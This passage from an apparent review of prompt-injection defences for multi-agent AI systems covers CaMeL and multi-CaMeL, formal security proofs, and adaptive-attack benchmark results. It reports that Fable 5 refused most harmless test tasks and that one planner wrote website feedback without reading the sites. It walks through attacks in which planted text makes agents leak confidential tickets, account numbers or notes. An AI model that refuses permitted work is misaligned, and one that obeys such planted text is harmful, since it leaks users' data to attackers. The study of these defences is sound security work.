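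When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on each agent in this setup, the attack failed in all five trials. That is a small sample, but the reason for the result is clear. The attack works only if the database agent adds a query of the private table, and that agent's program was complete before it read any data. In the job-applicant case, the user's own request had already brought the private data out of the database, so the attack only had to influence the last agent. Running CaMeL on each agent protects the agent that first reads the planted text, but not an agent that later receives that text as an instruction.

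ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product, has had a related weakness. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (November 2025) describes an attack on it demonstrated by Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni. By default, agents on the platform could find each other and pass on work. Costello used an account with few permissions to file a support ticket with instructions in its description. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's. The agents were using the administrator's permissions, and the attack worked even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

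ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and having a person supervise powerful tools. AppOmni sells software that monitors agents. A fixed plan for the first agent would probably have stopped this attack, because categorising a ticket doesn't require a second agent that edits records.

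### When control-flow integrity carries over

Peters-Gill and colleagues also have a proof that boundary laundering is not peculiar to their example. It covers systems in which the agents form a tree, with the user's agent at the top and exactly one parent for every other agent. Such a system has control-flow integrity if its whole run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible in two ways:

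- For any tool an agent has, some request leads the agent to call it and return the result.
- For any two calls an agent can make, including calls to other agents, some request leads it to make one and then the other, with the later call's arguments depending on the earlier call's result. The two calls may use the same tool.

Under these assumptions, a system of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data, even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

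To prove this, take the agent that has the untrusted tool. The tree contains at least one other agent, so this one has a child or a parent. If it has a child, some request leads it to call the tool and then write the child's instruction from the result, so the child plans from untrusted data. If it has a parent, the parent can ask it to call the tool and return the result, then call the agent again with an instruction based on that result, so the agent receives its own untrusted data as an instruction. The failure can therefore occur with just an orchestrator and one helper.

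The assumptions are reasonable for a general-purpose assistant, since "summarise this and send it to Julie" is already the kind of request they require. But the proof shows only that some request exposes the system, and many requests may be safe. It also treats any dependence on untrusted data as a violation, which is a little too broad. Elsewhere, Peters-Gill and colleagues allow a program to use a tool's output to choose between two prewritten instructions, and they class this as branch steering. The serious failure occurs when the untrusted text itself can enter the instruction. A developer could prevent that by having agents accept only fixed commands, but would lose much of the flexibility that makes delegation useful.

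### Separate channels for instructions and values

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, still lets agents give each other instructions in ordinary language but keeps tool results out of them. Each call to another agent has two parts. In the job-applicant case, the orchestrator's last step would change roughly like this:

```
# CaMeL on each agent
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)

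# Multi-CaMeL
notification_agent(
    message="Send the provided summary to Julie via Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner reads only the message. Its program fetches the summary at run time with a special tool, `get_variable`, so the planner never reads the planted text and isn't prompted by it to add an email. Julie may still receive a summary containing the text.

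The planner models have instructions to use the two parts this way, but a model could still paste a tool result into a message. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter therefore rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The values in `variables` keep their capability tags when they reach the next agent, so its policies still apply to them.

The rule about messages is enough for control-flow integrity. The orchestrator's program depends only on the user's request. None of its messages contain tool output, so the programs of the agents it calls also depend only on trusted text, and so do the programs of any agents they call in turn. Together, the programs form one large plan that untrusted data can't extend, although the data can still affect which branches run.

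Trail of Bits had recommended something similar in 2025. Its post proposes attaching a record of sources to each input and adding to that record as the input moves between agents. The layer that coordinates the agents would run the checks, outside any individual agent. *SafeFlow* (2026) also copies labels across messages between agents, and doesn't let a model's explanation remove a label.

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee depends on the interpreter detecting every way a message could depend on a tool result. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, in which Garby and colleagues found gaps. For example, a variable can keep its trusted tag even though its value depends on an untrusted condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their code inherits this problem, so the argument above applies fully to the protocol but not yet to the implementation.

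### Nine successful attacks

To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents per suite and adds an orchestrator. The Workspace suite, for instance, has separate agents for email, calendar and files. Splitting up the tools didn't make the tasks much harder. Without CaMeL, the five models scored between 4.1 points lower and 5.2 points higher than on the original benchmark.

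They ran 949 injected cases for each model in each setting. The share of attacks that succeeded was as follows.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

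Two old models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs. All of them involved boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped every one. However, AgentDojo's attacks weren't written with agent boundaries in mind. The 0.2% therefore measures how often such attacks cross a boundary by accident, and an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could probably succeed more often.

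In one of the nine, the user asks the agents to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and CaMeL on each agent, the orchestrator copied the text of Dora's website into its instruction to the Slack agent. The Slack agent then followed instructions hidden in that text and sent a link to a third person. With multi-CaMeL, a similar injection in the same task failed.

Neither run produced real feedback, though. The first sent Dora her own website's text under a short greeting. In the second, the planner wrote the feedback itself without reading either site, and praised Dora's "clean design and user-friendly interface". Peters-Gill and colleagues count that task as completed.

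### What it costs in completed tasks

They also measured how much useful work the agents could still do on MultiAgentDojo without attacks and on IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). *AssetOpsBench* tests an orchestrator and four specialised agents on questions about industrial equipment, such as which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. A language model judges the results. Peters-Gill and colleagues excluded 29 of the 141 tasks because the data those tasks needed didn't exist.

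| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
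| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this further drop modest and expect stronger models to perform better under the restrictions.

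The results behind those averages vary widely by model. GPT-4.1 scored 16.1 points lower with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL on each agent, while Fable 5 and Flash Lite scored slightly higher. Most of these figures have margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so small differences mean little. The evidence that stronger models lose less also comes largely from GPT-5.5, which lost 5.4 points with CaMeL on each agent. Fable 5 lost 21.4, more than GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MultiAgentDojo, multi-CaMeL lowers scores by a further 8.7 points on average, which is harder to call modest.

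As in single-agent CaMeL, most failures came from committing to a program in advance. Delegation adds another source of error, because an agent that can't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returns data for similar ones. An ordinary orchestrator could notice the substitution when it read the answer, but a CaMeL program written before the answer arrived may continue with the wrong data.

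All of these tests ran without policies, so they don't measure how well multi-CaMeL stops attacks that only change a value, such as an account number. Policies would probably also make multi-CaMeL complete fewer tasks, since they nearly halved CaMeL's completion rate in Garby and colleagues' Banking tests.

### GPT-5.5's zero and Fable 5's refusals

On this benchmark, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so multi-CaMeL's only measurable effect on the model was to lower its completion rate by 20.6 points. A company that relied on this test alone would have no reason to use multi-CaMeL with GPT-5.5.

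But the attacks in the test are fixed, and GPT-5.5 does much worse against attacks that adapt to it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,024 browsing tasks with injections found on real websites. The original injections succeeded in 0.49% of the tasks. When a program could revise each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 65.23%. In *SecPO* (2026), a similar search with up to 800 attempts per case succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 11.3% of 80 AgentDojo cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn against reading the zero as general robustness.

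Fable 5's refusals of harmless tasks also make its results hard to interpret. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it refused 52 of the 97 such tasks on MultiAgentDojo. They suggest that it may associate the benchmark's environment with attacks and respond cautiously even when there is no attack.

Anthropic's safeguards are another possible explanation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), separate classifiers deliberately block some probably harmless requests, with a larger safety margin than for any earlier model. These classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When they block a request, developers using Anthropic's API receive a refusal unless they have set up another model to take over. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge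 Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 items on a medical benchmark because of such blocks. But biology is one of the areas the classifiers target, while MultiAgentDojo consists mostly of emails, bookings and payments, so this result doesn't settle the question.

The count of 52 is also odd. If Fable 5 had refused that many tasks in the run without CaMeL, it could have completed at most 45, but its score of 69.1% means it completed 67. Perhaps the 52 are tasks that it refused in at least one of the three settings, though the paper doesn't explain this. On the 45 tasks without refusals, Fable 5 completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version, so CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 6.7 points instead of about 16. The refusals may also have kept Fable 5's attack success rate low, because an agent that refuses a task doesn't carry out the attacker's instructions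 either.

### Shared memory and other companies' agents

Multi-CaMeL covers only agents arranged in a tree, where every exchange is a parent's call or the reply to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to agents with several parents if an agent doesn't carry its history from one call into the next. Agents that talk as equals or share a memory are harder to protect, because there may be no clear point at which to separate instructions from values. In one of Trail of Bits' demonstrations, a hostile web page leads an agent to save a false user preference in its memory. When the agent later visits a different page, it acts on that preference as if the user had set it.

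When agents from different companies delegate to each other, both must also run the same protocol and trust each other's tags. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) gives the example of a personal assistant that passes part of a task to a letting agency's intake agent. No single system can observe the whole exchange. The paper considers having the sender attach a score for how far it trusts a request. A score without evidence is worse than none if the receiver simply believes it, but sending the evidence would expose one company's conversation logs to the other. A CaMeL tag records sources rather than a judgement about trust, but the letting agency would still have to take the sender's word for it. AP2 avoids this problem for purchases by giving the merchant a signature to check, but multi-CaMeL has no equivalent yet.

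## What can be proved about these designs

If no attacks succeed on AgentDojo, we know only that the benchmark's own attacks failed. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has written yet, as long as they fit its assumptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved a result about which steps can run in trees of agents. Other proofs from 2026 are about what an attacker can learn or cause, and much of the work was finding a property that a useful agent could satisfy.

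### Noninterference and intended disclosure

The classical property is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that what an outsider sees does not depend on secrets. For an agent, the secrets are the user's data. The attacker writes some of the text that the agent reads and sees any calls that reach them, such as an email to their address. Let Act(r) be the attacker's text in a run r, and Obs(r) what the attacker sees. Noninterference requires that for any two runs, even with different user data,

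if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂), then Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)

A pair of runs that breaks this rule is a leak, because the attacker can tell the two sets of data apart.

Many useful assistants violate noninterference by design. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Different calendars produce different replies, so noninterference fails even though the assistant works as intended. A declassification policy could list what the assistant may release, but someone would have to write one for each task.

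Counting every obeyed injection as a leak would also be too strict. If a stranger's email instructs the assistant to send the calendar, the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### The reference agent

In November 2026, Dongol proposed using relative security, a property that researchers first developed for processors with flaws like Spectre. It compares the real agent with a reference agent whose model reads untrusted text as data but never follows instructions in it. Both agents run the same plan under the same monitor, which is ordinary code that allows or denies each tool call.

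The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak everything the real agent leaks. For every pair of runs in which the real agent leaks, the reference agent must have a leaking pair with the same user data, though the attacker's email may differ. The calendar assistant is relatively secure because a genuine meeting request makes the reference agent send the calendar too. But if the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it is not relatively secure, because no email makes the reference agent do that.

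Allowing a different email makes the property weaker than it may seem. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret number and replies only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the number itself. The reference can distinguish any two numbers if the outsider guesses one of them, so relative security accepts the injection. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version, which rejects this injection because the reference's email can't depend on the secret.

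### Summarising an email

In Dongol's main example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent's plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, but the plan doesn't include doing so. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page whose address includes Alice's account number.

A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws certain tools once the agent reads untrusted text.

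| Step | Without a fence | With a fence |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the account number | Web tool available | Web tool available |
| Read the email | Web tool still available | Monitor withdraws the web tool |
| Model obeys the email and requests the page | Allowed, and the attacker receives the number | Denied, and the attacker sees nothing |
| Show the summary | As planned | As planned |

Without the fence, two different account numbers lead the real agent to request two different addresses. The reference agent never requests a page, so only the real agent leaks the account number, and relative security fails. With the fence, the model can still try to fetch the page, but the attempt has no visible effect.

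Dongol's fence theorem extends this result to every plan. If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call at the first untrusted read, and never gives those tools back, the agent is relatively secure under these conditions:

- Each injection that the model obeys makes one tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It may put secrets in the call, but the secrets and the monitor's responses can't affect when it obeys.
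- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that the monitor allows, but not their timing or the denied calls.
- The run eventually ends.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it and the reference agent waits. Otherwise, both agents take the same step. Every run of the real agent therefore has a matching reference run with the same secrets, attacker's text and visible calls. This match also satisfies the stricter version of relative security. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, has verified the whole argument.

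An injection that can run a small program may leak data without making a call, for example by copying a secret into a variable that the plan later sends. The theorem still holds if the program runs in a sandbox that discards its changes and the fence also blocks further reads that the program could request.

An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor returns them while the old email is still in the conversation, the model can still obey that email, so the agent has to start a fresh session first. Dongol's proof for endless runs also assumes that the model can't go on obeying injections forever. Long-term memory can carry an injection into the fresh session. In an attack on ChatGPT that Johann Rehberger reported in 2024, an instruction saved in the assistant's memory returned in every later conversation. Dongol's model of this attack leaks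 unless the monitor treats the memory as untrusted text too.

A fence can also block the user's own tasks. An agent can't read an email and then reply to it if the fence withdraws the sending tool. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, a fence on pull requests would have stopped the leak, but also stopped the agent from proposing a fix for the issue it had just read. Relative security doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tools. A monitor that denied every call would trivially satisfy relative security, so a proof of it is only useful alongside a measurement of completed tasks.

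### Why the fence comes first

A processor's fence against Spectre goes just before the code that could leak. That is too late for an agent, because an injection adds its own leaking call, which the model can make at any point after it reads the text. Dongol compares three plans in which the agent locks its own sending tool:

| Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
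| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Anything already in memory, such as data from an earlier session |
| Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

Limits on the number of calls have the same weakness. Suppose the monitor allows one email per run. If the plan reads untrusted text before sending that email, an injection in the text can use the email to send a secret, just as it could use Alice's general approval for the "send" tool. If the plan sends the email first, the injection can't send another.

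### Private notes in a planned reply

Splitting an agent between a planner and a quarantined model prevents an injection from adding a call, but it doesn't prevent a leak through a planned call. In Dongol's example, the plan reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. A model that ignores the injection in the email would base its reply on the email alone, but one that follows it can quote the notes, which the plan then sends to the attacker.

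CaMeL-style tags stop this because the reply depends partly on the notes, so the interpreter tags it as private and the monitor refuses to send it. Dongol has proved this secure for every possible behaviour of the quarantined model. But the tag is the same whether or not the reply quotes the notes, so the monitor also refuses a reply that doesn't quote them, and the plan never achieves anything.

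The notes still leak if the attacker can see the arguments of refused requests, for example in an error message or a shared log. The refused reply contains the notes, so showing it to the attacker has the same effect as sending it. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in this example.

Tags can also miss a leak through the plan's branches. Suppose the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both digits are public constants, so they pass the check, but that answer can depend on the notes. Dongol's tags follow CaMeL's normal mode, which doesn't track conditions. CaMeL also has a strict mode designed to close this gap, but Dongol leaves that mode for later work. The bank-balance email that CaMeL refused to send is a similar case, so that refusal presumably relied on the strict mode.

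### Harm without a leak

Relative security covers only what an attacker learns. If injected text makes an agent pay the attacker, the agent can still satisfy relative security, because the payment may reveal nothing. Later in November, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) added a property for actions. An agent has relative integrity if, for every sequence of actions an attacker can cause, the reference could carry out the same sequence given the same trusted inputs but possibly different untrusted text.

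Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Relative integrity fails if the agent obeys an instruction in the invoice to make a second payment to Mallory or to delete the email afterwards, because no invoice could make the reference do either. But it holds if the agent obeys an instruction to pay Mallory instead of Bob, because the reference would also have paid Mallory if the invoice had named her as the payee. The property therefore doesn't protect against false account numbers, which need a separate rule such as a list of approved payees.

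A published attack can violate one of the two properties while satisfying the other. The extra payment in AgentDojo's Banking suite satisfies relative security but violates relative integrity. EchoLeak violates relative security, but it satisfies relative integrity if Copilot's answers normally contain images, because an honest email could have led to the same image request.

Dongol's third property, relative robustness, requires the reference to reproduce a leak and the accompanying actions in the same runs. Suppose a support desk uses a language model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential. The reference lets anyone check whether a guessed credential is right, and it sends order details to an honest customer, so an injection that fools the model doesn't violate the first two properties. But the attacker can now get every customer's details with a single email,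 whereas with the reference they would have to know or guess each credential.

Dongol found a real model behaving this way in recordings of Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts that should grant access only to someone with a secret code. One 18-character input opened 43 accounts, though it wasn't the code for any of them. Dongol selected these accounts because the input worked on them, so they don't show how common the failure is. The fix is to check the credential in ordinary code, as Meta should have done with the email addresses in its support system.

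The table gives Dongol's verdicts on small example agents. Some of them hold only for the particular attack in the example.

| Defence | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Lock after the untrusted read | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| List of allowed web addresses | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Marking untrusted text for the model | Fails | Fails | Fails |
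| Two models without tags | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Two models with tags | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Model that checks credentials | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Marking untrusted text cannot be proved to work, because the proofs assume the attacker chooses how the model behaves, including whether it ignores the marks. A real model may follow the marks most of the time, but only testing can show whether it does.

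### The LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, first published February 2026) returns to noninterference itself. It presents the LLMbda calculus, a minimal programming language for agents. A program can prompt a model, run code that the model writes, and copy or clear a conversation. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. Programmers can therefore build the separation between a planner and a quarantined model in the language, instead of relying on a fixed architecture.

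Garby and colleagues have proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that generate code. Language models give random answers, so the theorem compares probabilities of final results. It also allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. Suppose two starting points look the same to an observer, and runs from them fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂. If Δ is the statistical distance between the results the observer sees, then

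Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

If both programs always finish, the observer sees exactly the same distribution of results. If each fails to finish 2% of the time, the distance between the two distributions is at most 0.02. The theorem also applies to integrity, where it means untrusted text can't influence a result labelled trusted.

The theorem rules out a gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a variable `rich` to true and changes it to false on a branch that runs only when the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, that branch never runs, so CaMeL never tags `rich` as private, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. In LLMbda, the conversation is the only thing a program can change in this way, and the interpreter stops any program that tries to add to a public conversation from a branch that depends on a secret. Stopping can also reveal information,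 so the theorem has to allow for programs that don't finish.

A program can also endorse untrusted data, just as the user can in Prudentia. A second theorem guarantees that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets. Endorsement does weaken integrity, because an endorsed account number passes the same checks as one the user typed.

The theorems describe the actual interpreter that runs the agent, which is written in the proof language Lean. Garby and colleagues used it to build an agent called Randori, which tries out its plan on made-up data before it touches the real data, so errors during practice can't reveal anything private. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 75% of AgentDojo's Banking tasks, twice the rate the team measured for CaMeL with CaMeL's policies on.

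Part of that advantage comes from endorsement, and Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Without endorsement, Randori completed 62.5% of tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5, down from 75% and 64.6%. These figures come from 16 tasks with three runs each, so the margins of error are around 20 points. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded with endorsement, and none of 864 succeeded without it. Both successful attacks relied on a payment file that the attacker had replaced, as did one of the successful attacks on CaMeL. The planner had endorsed the file's contents, so the attacks did not violate the theorems.

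### Checking the plan before it runs

Dongol and Garby and colleagues prove their theorems once, for whole classes of agents. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, instead checks each CaMeL plan before it runs.

CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state model. Each state represents a point in the program and records which tool the plan calls there, which tools it may already have called and which arguments come from untrusted sources. Loops could run any number of times, so the model allows either another round or an exit at each pass. A standard program called a model checker then examines every path.

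The policies are formulas in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The rule that the recipient of a direct message must be trusted becomes

AG(send_message → recipient_trusted)

A rule that every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on becomes

AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

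CaMeL's own policies can't naturally express the ticket rule, because they check one call at a time. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path to the violation, and CaMeLoT uses that path to prompt the planner for a corrected plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in full. Most of the others depend on facts that aren't available until the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those during the run. CaMeL and CaMeLoT reached the same decision on 59 of the 75 plans that remained after excluding 22 tasks where the plan didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeLoT accepted nine plans that CaMeL blocked and rejected seven that CaMeL allowed. It probably rejected those seven because it treats uncertain sources as untrusted.

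CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe plans in a test for a security operations team, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows the range of possible rules rather than fairly comparing the two systems. In a related test, the user asked the agent to skip an approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. CaMeL's fixed plan offers no protection in that case, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted.

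### What the proofs take for granted

A plan can be wrong without any attack. Dongol describes an agent with a bug that makes it pay both Bob and Mallory, whatever the invoice contains. This agent satisfies relative integrity because no outside text changed what it did. CaMeLoT can catch some such mistakes by deriving rules from the user's request, but a language model has to propose those rules. The model identified the exact set of required actions for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

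Relative security also needs a plan to compare against. An agent whose model chooses each call as it goes, like the FIDES planner, has no such plan, so Dongol's theorems don't apply to it directly. The theorems also exclude tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

The proofs also mostly exclude side channels. The fence theorem compares only runs with the same number of visible calls between consecutive untrusted reads, so it doesn't rule out leaking a secret through the number of messages. Garby and colleagues' theorem compares final results, not how long the agent took to reach them. Dongol's proofs also assume that showing the user an answer has no effect outside the agent. That assumption failed in EchoLeak, where the browser loaded an image in the answer.

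All of the proofs depend on correct labels. Dongol points out that a calendar is not a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it. If a developer labels it trusted anyway, reading an invitation doesn't trigger the fence, and a stranger's text can reach the model while all its tools are still available. Garby and colleagues rely on the developer to label each source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. They also model the tools and their data as part of the program, so connecting the agent to a real bank or mailbox adds code that their theorems don't cover.

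## How the defences fare when others test them

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from the defences' designers, and nearly all are for attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence first, or at least try again after a failure. Several groups have since tested defences under harsher conditions, or re-run them on tasks the designers didn't choose.

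### What a fixed set of attacks measures

AgentDojo's standard attack has had the same public wording since 2024. A filter can learn to recognise that wording without getting better at recognising injections in general. Models can learn it too, and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) says many newer ones, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, were probably trained on it.

The benchmark's goals also favour designs with a fixed plan, as Garby and colleagues found in the Banking suite. Li, Cao and Xiao, who designed ToolFence, sorted the 629 cases of the 2024 release by the tools each attack needs. In 524 of them, the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't use, so a fixed plan should be enough to stop the attack. Another 20 have no comparable tool call. Only the remaining 85, about one in seven, test whether a defence tracks where values came from, because these attacks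 use only the task's own tools and change an argument, such as the recipient.

The best-known demonstration of the problem is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two simple defences, one that marks untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request after it, had held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as little as 1%. Against an automated search, both failed more than 95% of the time. Participants in a competition with over 500 entrants also found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

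Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model. All twelve defences relied on prompts, training or filters, and some were also meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. None was a system like CaMeL, although five of CaMeL's ten designers worked on the study. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model to recognise or resist hostile text, but it is not evidence for or against designs that limit what the agent can do.

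### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues argued that such designs, like the twelve broken defences, had earned their reputation mostly on fixed benchmarks. They then ran a small adaptive test of Progent, in which a model writes rules for each task and ordinary code enforces them. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote the rules. Progent's designers had used GPT-4o to write them. Narisetty's team ran the test three times on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites.

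| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack was designed to persuade the model that writes Progent's rules to permit the attacker's action. On average it did worse than the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording mild enough to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey, so the weakness of the attack may explain the 2.6% as much as Progent's defence does.

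Narisetty and colleagues tested one defence on one weak model with one attack template. They say the result is consistent with the idea that rules outside the model are harder to beat, but doesn't establish it. The zero attack success rates in Workspace don't measure Progent's effect, because the agent ignored those injections even when undefended. The three runs repeated the same tasks with the model's randomness turned down, so their close agreement doesn't show how Progent would do on other tasks. The researchers didn't try an attack that uses only tools the rules allow, which they name as the next experiment. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of design.

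In this setting, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

### Ten defences against an attacker who can retry

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. The attacker uses a language model to revise each injection over six rounds, and learns only how often each version succeeded, not which defence is in place or what the user asked for. This attacker is far weaker than the one Nasr and colleagues assumed, and closer to a stranger who posts text and waits to see whether money arrives.

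Even so, the revised attacks got past some defences that had looked perfect. PIGuard, a classifier that removes sentences it flags as injections, stopped every standard attack on every model, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time with GPT-4o-mini.

Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, followed by the success rate of the revised attacks.

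| Model | No defence | PIGuard | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 43.9% / 28.0% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 33.3% / 4.6% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 45.6% / 10.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 47.4% / 5.1% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 47.4% / 0.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

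Ma and colleagues ran the most faithful outside test of CaMeL's security so far, because they used the designers' own code and policies. Revising the injections barely helped the attacker, and the attack success rate against CaMeL was between 0% and 1.8% with both the standard and revised versions. Every success was in the Travel suite, which includes the hotel recommendation that CaMeL doesn't try to prevent and that AgentDojo can mistakenly count as a successful attack.

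The attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more open. Some requests, such as "do everything on my to-do list", name no action, so outside text determines what the agent does. With an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the revised attacks succeeded in 79.2% of these cases, compared with 32.3% when the user had specified everything. Progent blocked most attacks, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it let through 5 of the 24 attacks on these open requests. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but the result fits the concern that a list of permissions can only be as narrow as the request it is based on.

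Ma and colleagues left out the Workspace suite, where their agents too often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Some of the researchers helped design three of the ten defences (PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE), but that gives them no obvious reason to favour CaMeL.

### What CaMeL costs in other hands

CaMeL completed between 25 and 51 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent in these tests, far more than the seven-point gap its designers reported with o3. A weaker planner explains part of this, since GPT-4o-mini with CaMeL completed only 2 of the 20 Travel tasks. But the newer models had no such trouble. GPT-5.4-mini completed 70% of Travel tasks with or without CaMeL, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 55% either way. Both lost most heavily in Slack:

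| Suite | GPT-5.4-mini, no defence | GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL | Claude Haiku 4.5, no defence | Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 43.8% | 56.3% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 95.2% | 42.9% | 95.2% | 23.8% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

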